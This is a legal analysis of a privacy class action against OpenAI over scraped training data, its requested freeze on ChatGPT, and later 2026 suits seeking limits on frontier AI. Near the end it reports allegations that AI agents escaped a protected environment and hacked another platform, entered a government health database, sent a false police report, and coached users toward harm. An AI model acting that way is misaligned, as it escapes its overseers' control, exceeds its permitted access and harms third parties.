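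Individuals cannot sue directly for these violations, so the lawyers used the UCL, which lets people challenge business practices that break other laws. But the consumer privacy act bars its use as the basis for a private suit under another law. The lawyers also argued that the scraping was "unfair", a separate ground on which a judge may weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness. Anyone who sues under the UCL must have lost money or property, so the UCL claim partly depended on the property argument too.

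### The smaller claims

In the Illinois biometric count, the lawyers alleged that OpenAI had scanned the facial geometry of people in online photos to train DALL-E. This could have cost OpenAI $1,000 to $5,000 per violation, but they offered no evidence that it had measured anyone's face rather than training on whole pictures. For negligence, they needed to show that the companies owed a duty of care to practically everyone online, and they mostly just asserted it. Failure to warn is a product-liability claim, normally about injuries from dangerous products, so it was a poor fit for undisclosed data collection.

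### How similar suits have fared

Clarkson's July 2023 suit against Google, *J.L. v. Alphabet*, could have decided whether scraping public posts invades anyone's privacy, which *P.M.* did not. According to Knowing Machines' *J.L. v. Alphabet*, the lead plaintiff was a bestselling author and journalist, and the plaintiffs accused Google of training its chatbot Bard on what they had posted online. They sued over copyright as well as privacy, and later dropped Alphabet and Google DeepMind, leaving only Google LLC. The plaintiffs continued the case after a June 2024 dismissal that cited the *Cousart* order, but it went forward as *In re Google Generative AI Copyright Litigation* and apparently never settled the privacy question.

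Other plaintiffs have had trouble showing a concrete injury, which a person needs to sue in federal court. In *Popa v. Microsoft* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that a visitor to a pet-supply website could not sue over software that recorded her clicks and mouse movements, because she had not identified anything embarrassing or otherwise private that the software had collected. Under this approach, P.M.'s dating messages would help him more than his Stack Overflow answers, but he would need some reason to think OpenAI had the messages.

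In July 2026 a San Jose judge dismissed a suit accusing Google of switching on its Gemini AI in Gmail, Chat and another service without users' consent. MLex's *Claims against Google over Gemini AI privacy dismissed by US judge* (2026) quotes the finding that the allegations were "insufficient to allege an injury in fact". The plaintiffs had already amended their complaint, according to Mealey's *AI Privacy Suit Against Google Dismissed For Lack Of Alleged Specific Harm* (2026), but the judge allowed them to try again.

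Website policies can also affect privacy claims. Kim (2025) reported in *Google, Meta Beat BlueChew Users' Privacy Suit, For Now* that a California judge cited the seller's revised policy in dismissing a suit over data from people buying erectile dysfunction medication.

Privacy claims can fail even when they involve children's data. Bloomberg Law's *Google Beats Children's Privacy Suit Over Online Data Collection* (2024) describes a ruling in which Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen found that the plaintiffs had not shown that Google's routine commercial collection of children's data on YouTube was "highly offensive". Still, in August 2025 Google agreed to pay $30 million to settle claims before the same judge about children's data on YouTube.

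In *Rodriguez v. Google*, a San Francisco jury awarded about $425 million in September 2025 to people whose app activity Google had continued to collect after they turned off a privacy setting. The jury accepted their privacy claims but rejected a claim under California's computer-access law. Those plaintiffs could show that Google had ignored a choice it offered them, but the non-users in *P.M.* had no similar choice from OpenAI to cite.

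### The 2026 suits over ChatGPT data

Three proposed class actions filed in 2026 concern ChatGPT users' data. None of them depends on scraping.

Amargo Couture of San Diego sued in May over tracking code on ChatGPT's website, on behalf of everyone in the United States who has visited the site. PPC Land's *ChatGPT sued over secret data transfers to Meta and Google* lists claims under ECPA, two sections of CIPA and California privacy law. Couture alleges that the code sent users' queries and identifiers to Meta and Google in real time. This allegation fits the wiretap laws much better than the P.M. theory about the API, because it identifies clear outside recipients and a specific way for messages to reach them.

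OpenAI argues that users consented. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a federal judge to toss a ChatGPT user's privacy suit* (2026) reports that the company moved to dismiss the case in July, citing a policy that told users their prompts go to vendors and service providers. It asked for a hearing on 5 October. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that OpenAI repeated the argument in August, when the motion was still before Judge Marilyn Huff. In *Calhoun* (2024), the Ninth Circuit revived a case against Google because the lower court had not asked whether a reasonable user reading Google's disclosures would think they were agreeing to the data collection. That decision may help Couture, because a reasonable ChatGPT user might not think of Meta as a service provider.

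In September, two users sued OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. They claimed that OpenAI misled people about how private their conversations are, because workers at other companies read millions of them without users' consent. That month, Constantin (2026) had reported on OpenAI's use of paid reviewers in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*. When Law360 covered the case, it was at the complaint stage, and the court had not ruled on whether the users had consented.

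The suit closest to *P.M.* is *Doe v. OpenAI Foundation*, which a parent filed on 13 October for two children in Hawaii, aged 12 and 16. According to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs*, the suit alleges that OpenAI took sensitive data from millions of children without valid consent and trained its models on it. The proposed class covers everyone in the United States who accepted ChatGPT's terms while under 18 and entered any data.

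Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026) explains the legal theory in the children's suit, which is narrower than Clarkson's. Under California law, a child's statement that a parent has agreed does not count as consent, and a minor cannot make a contract about personal property that is not in their immediate possession or control. The plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT's terms, including the private arbitration clause, are therefore void for children. This argument could remove OpenAI's consent defence, but the contract rule helps the plaintiffs only if a court treats children's data as personal property, which again raises the question of whether data is property.

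The plaintiffs also want a stake in OpenAI, or its cash value, in proportion to the amount of text each child contributed. They compare this to compensating the owner of stolen grapes for the value of the wine. A judge approved a similar arrangement in March 2025, in a settlement that gave people in Clearview's database a 23% stake in that company. When Bot Mutiny reported on the case the day after it was filed, OpenAI had not responded in court and no judge had ruled on the claims.

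## Why did a privacy suit ask a court to pause ChatGPT?

The *P.M.* plaintiffs first asked the court to freeze OpenAI's business, and they also sought a share of its income. Their lawyers argued that the defendants had taken people's data to build something that might end civilisation, so if the court found the taking unlawful, it should keep the products off the market until they were safe.

The plaintiffs asked for far more than a privacy claim could support. If they had won, a judge could plausibly have ordered OpenAI to disclose its data sources, let people opt out, and delete some data and perhaps some models. The demands about superhuman intelligence had almost nothing to do with the wrongs alleged in the fifteen counts.

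### The prayer for relief

A complaint ends with a prayer for relief, which lists what the plaintiffs want from the court. In this one, Clarkson Law Firm asked for a "temporary freeze on commercial access to and commercial development of the Products" until the companies convinced the judge that they had met "some or all" of eleven conditions. The table lists the main conditions and how closely each relates to the alleged taking of data.

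| Condition | Connection to the data claims |
| --- | --- |
| An independent "AI Council" of "thought leaders" approves uses of the products in advance | Weak |
| The products can follow a code of "human-like ethical principles", and the companies answer for their outputs | Weak |
| The companies protect personal data and monitor their networks for threats | Fairly close |
| They disclose what data they collect, from where and from whom | Close |
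| They let everyone opt out, stop taking data illegally, and delete or pay for the data or the algorithms built on it | Close |
| They add measures to stop the technology "surpassing human intelligence and harming others" | None |
| They pay class members "data dividends" from a percentage of gross revenue | Close, but as compensation |
| They confirm that they have deleted class members' personal and health information, unless they can justify keeping it | Close |

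"Some or all" is a strange standard for a court order because it leaves unclear when the freeze would end. A judge could have lifted it once OpenAI published a better privacy policy, which might take weeks, or kept it until the company could guarantee that its technology would never outsmart and harm people, which nobody knew how to do. The lawyers also didn't specify who would choose the AI Council or what would count as a separate "use" of a chatbot that people use for many different tasks.

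The suit demanded that the companies delete the data or pay for it. The option to pay mattered because the lawyers also alleged that nobody can effectively remove a person's information from a model after training. If so, complete deletion would have meant withdrawing the existing models and training new ones.

The lawyers did not name a percentage for the data dividends. They alleged that the companies had made hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue from the data of hundreds of millions of people. If the revenue were $500 million and the fund took 10%, 250 million people would get 20 cents each. The cost to OpenAI could still have been serious, because a company owes a charge on gross revenue even when it is losing money.

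Separately from the freeze, the plaintiffs asked for:

- actual damages, for both economic and other harm
- statutory damages, which are amounts set by law, such as $50 under the New York statute
- restitution and disgorgement, meaning the return of what the companies had gained
- triple damages where the law allows them
- punitive damages and "exemplary" damages, which are two names for the same thing in California
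- interest, legal fees and costs

The prayer contains no total. News reports at the time put the potential damages at $3 billion.

### What the freeze would have covered

In paragraph 246 of the complaint, the lawyers described the freeze as modest. It would pause only the "unfettered and further commercial deployment" of the products, while AI research and development continued "unaffected". They said the United States had to stay in the worldwide AI arms race, although the complaint opened by blaming the companies for starting it.

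The prayer for relief is broader, covering commercial access as well as deployment, which most naturally means that existing customers would be cut off too. The products included ChatGPT, DALL-E and Microsoft's speech model VALL-E, along with the versions of ChatGPT built into other software. Paid subscriptions, the API and the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine would probably all have stopped. It is less clear whether the request covered the free version of ChatGPT, since its users paid nothing but it was plainly part of a business.

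The prayer also covers "commercial development", which is hard to reconcile with leaving development unaffected. OpenAI trained its models to sell access to them, so its work on a successor to GPT-4 was both research and commercial development. The lawyers may have meant that OpenAI could keep building models as long as it did not prepare them for sale. If so, the freeze would have done little about the danger they emphasised most, because a system could escape human control inside a laboratory before anyone sold it.

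The lawyers cited the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 as support, but its signatories asked laboratories to stop *training* systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and did not ask OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT. The plaintiffs wanted to stop sales and let research continue. Their position was closer to a petition that same month for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, to investigate OpenAI and suspend the commercial deployment of its language models.

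### How the lawyers connected data to catastrophe

On the first page of their argument, the lawyers compared society to passengers boarding a plane. They wrote that "over half of the surveyed AI experts" believed the plane had at least a 10% chance of crashing and killing everyone. Their footnote quotes a *New York Times* essay by the historian Yuval Harari and two co-authors, but the quotation has "half" rather than "over half".

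The number comes from a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts. The group contacted about 4,300 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 738 who responded, only about 160 answered the relevant question, which was how likely it was that human inability to control future advanced AI would cause extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 10%, so the claim about experts rests on the roughly 80 people who answered 10% or more. A broader question, about extinction or disempowerment from future AI for any reason, had a median of 5%. Taken literally, the two medians are inconsistent, because the broader outcome cannot be less likely. But different people answered the two questions, and probably few of them had thought hard about the exact percentage.

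Still, the lawyers did not badly misrepresent the field. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers, and between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded. The bigger problem is that the 2022 survey is weak evidence that the products in the lawsuit were dangerous, because it was about future systems and the researchers answered it before ChatGPT existed.

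The lawyers also quoted Altman, Geoffrey Hinton and Jan Leike. Altman had said in June 2015, about six months before he co-founded OpenAI, that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". The lawyers attributed the remark to OpenAI's chief executive and gave its date only in a footnote. Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind these systems, had left Google that spring to speak freely about the risk of AI taking control. Leike, who led OpenAI's work on making AI systems follow human intentions, had asked on Twitter whether it was wise to "scramble to deeply integrate large language models everywhere in the economy".

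Leike's comment was the most useful to the plaintiffs because he worked for OpenAI and was talking about deploying current models. But he was worried about many systems failing at once, and neither he nor the other two were talking about personal data.

Clarkson Law Firm's press release most directly linked privacy to the dangers of AI, using an argument about consent. The firm described the possible use of AI in autonomous weapons, and the creation of an artificial general intelligence (a system at least as capable as people across most mental tasks) that works against humanity. It then alleged that people had not consented to the use of their information "for those purposes". The argument has some merit, because someone who shares a holiday photo with friends has not agreed to help build a weapon, and may reasonably care more about that than about a stranger seeing the photo.

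Even so, ChatGPT's danger and the invasion of privacy are separate problems. ChatGPT would have been just as dangerous if OpenAI had paid everyone on the web and obtained their signed consent, and scraping the same data to build a harmless spelling checker would have invaded privacy about as much. The danger might make the use of the data more offensive, but it is not an injury that privacy law exists to prevent. Judge Chhabria later addressed this kind of argument in his "town hall" remark about *Cousart*.

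### What a judge could have ordered

Winning a lawsuit does not automatically entitle plaintiffs to an injunction. Under *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a Supreme Court patent case, they must show an injury that money cannot repair, and the judge then weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest. In *Califano v. Yamasaki* (1979), the Supreme Court held that an injunction should burden the defendant no more than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief. Federal rules also require specific terms, so that the defendant knows what would violate the order. An order to follow "human-like ethical principles" would be hard to enforce under that requirement.

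If the plaintiffs had proved that OpenAI collected their data unlawfully, an order to stop would have followed easily. Disclosure and an opt-out would have helped people protect themselves in future, and deletion would have ended the use of data the company had already taken. The lawyers asked for something close to this in the complaint's counts on intrusion and stolen property, where they wanted the companies to stop unlawful tracking and destroy the data obtained through it.

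The privacy claims do not support the requests for an AI Council or a limit on machine intelligence. Stopping a future model from surpassing human intelligence would not return P.M.'s forum posts or make them private again.

In the plaintiffs' favor, courts do sometimes keep a product off the market because of how a company developed it. In *Lamb-Weston v. McCain Foods* (1991), the Ninth Circuit upheld an eight-month ban on a company's curly fries because it had probably used a rival's trade secrets to develop its process. The ban was meant to cancel the head start this gave the company. By analogy, OpenAI should not profit from ChatGPT while it still depends on stolen data. This is a respectable argument for a pause, but the pause would end once OpenAI had dealt with the data, whether or not its models were safe. The argument also assumes that the plaintiffs' rights in their data were comparable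 to a company's rights in a trade secret.

They could also point to the failure-to-warn count, in which the lawyers called the technology "unreasonably dangerous" and inadequately tested. Despite that language, the count was a weak basis for safety measures, because the harms they described were lost privacy, disrupted identities and misinformation, and the usual remedy for a missing warning is a warning. Morgan & Morgan dropped the count in September 2023, which weakened the connection further.

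The evidence about catastrophe probably fit best under the public-interest part of the test. A judge who had already found a privacy violation could consider wider dangers when deciding how strict to be. But the judge would also have had to consider the interests of more than 100 million registered users, many of whom relied on ChatGPT and had no complaint about it.

### Regulators' orders to delete algorithms

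The FTC's settlements are the nearest precedent for the demand to delete algorithms. In 2021 the agency settled with Everalbum, which ran the photo-storage app Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about face recognition, kept photos from closed accounts, and used customers' photos to develop its own face-recognition technology. Everalbum had to delete the photos from closed accounts and any face-recognition models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos.

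A year later WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled government allegations that it had collected children's data without proper parental consent through Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children as young as eight. WW paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with that data. Under the same terms, a small amount of unlawfully collected data might require OpenAI to destroy an entire ChatGPT model. The Kurbo case resembles that of K.S., the six-year-old plaintiff, more than P.M.'s.

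These orders show that deleting an algorithm is a realistic remedy for misusing personal data. They are weaker support for the *P.M.* plaintiffs than they look, because both companies agreed to the terms, so no judge had to rule on an objection that the remedy was disproportionate. The FTC was enforcing laws that private plaintiffs cannot enforce. Destroying a face-recognition system is also a much smaller step than destroying GPT-4. Neither order made a company wait for an outside panel to approve its products.

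Italy came closest to the freeze the suit requested. At the end of March 2023, its privacy regulator temporarily banned ChatGPT, and the service was offline there for about four weeks. OpenAI restored it after agreeing to check users' ages, make its privacy policy easier to find and let Europeans object to the use of their data for training. Clarkson's lawyers cited the ban as a response to the "gravity of potential harm", but the regulator's concerns and the changes that ended the ban were about data and children.

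### The 2026 suits to halt AI development

On 12 November 2026, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, all nonprofits, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business in California state court, asking for a different kind of pause. The introduction to their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) includes the same 2015 quotation from Altman, but their case does not depend on the taking of personal data.

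They have more evidence of harm than Clarkson's lawyers had in 2023. They allege that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a protected environment at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform. They also describe an agent that got into an Australian government health database and another that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

The remedy the nonprofits want is nearly the reverse of the one in *P.M.* EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that they want to bar the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than the best systems they had when the suit was filed. They also want to stop AI systems from directing research into more capable ones. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) describes the request more broadly, as a halt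 to new models. Under the narrower description, the companies could keep selling their existing products and release new ones that were no more capable. This remedy fits a fear of future systems much better than taking ChatGPT away from customers while research continues.

The legal theory fits better too. The nonprofits rely on the UCL, as Clarkson partly did, but they object to the development of dangerous AI itself. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they call unlawful:

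- letting AI systems improve themselves over and over
- trying to build artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- releasing advanced systems that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing systems that break into other people's computers
- releasing systems that their developers could lose control of

They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) describes as harm to public health and enjoyment.

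The nonprofits still have to show that they lost money or property. EconoTimes reports that Irreplaceable says it moved resources from other work to deal with AI risks. That may be enough, because California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). Justifying a ban on all more capable systems is harder. Hacking is already illegal, but an order against deploying systems that hack would be much narrower. For the wider ban, the nonprofits need a judge to accept that building more capable systems is itself unlawful or a nuisance, and no appellate court is known to have held that. According to Bot Mutiny, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled by the day after the filing.

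State governments are making similar requests. Florida's Attorney General sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, partly under the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices. In September the state filed a motion to stop OpenAI from building new models without outside oversight, and Claims Journal reported in mid-November that the judge had not yet ruled. Eight more states sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values, which is nearly as hard to define as Clarkson's condition about human intelligence.

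OpenAI announced its own pause after Florida's September motion. A spokesperson said the company had stopped training its most capable models and would not resume until they had additional safeguards.
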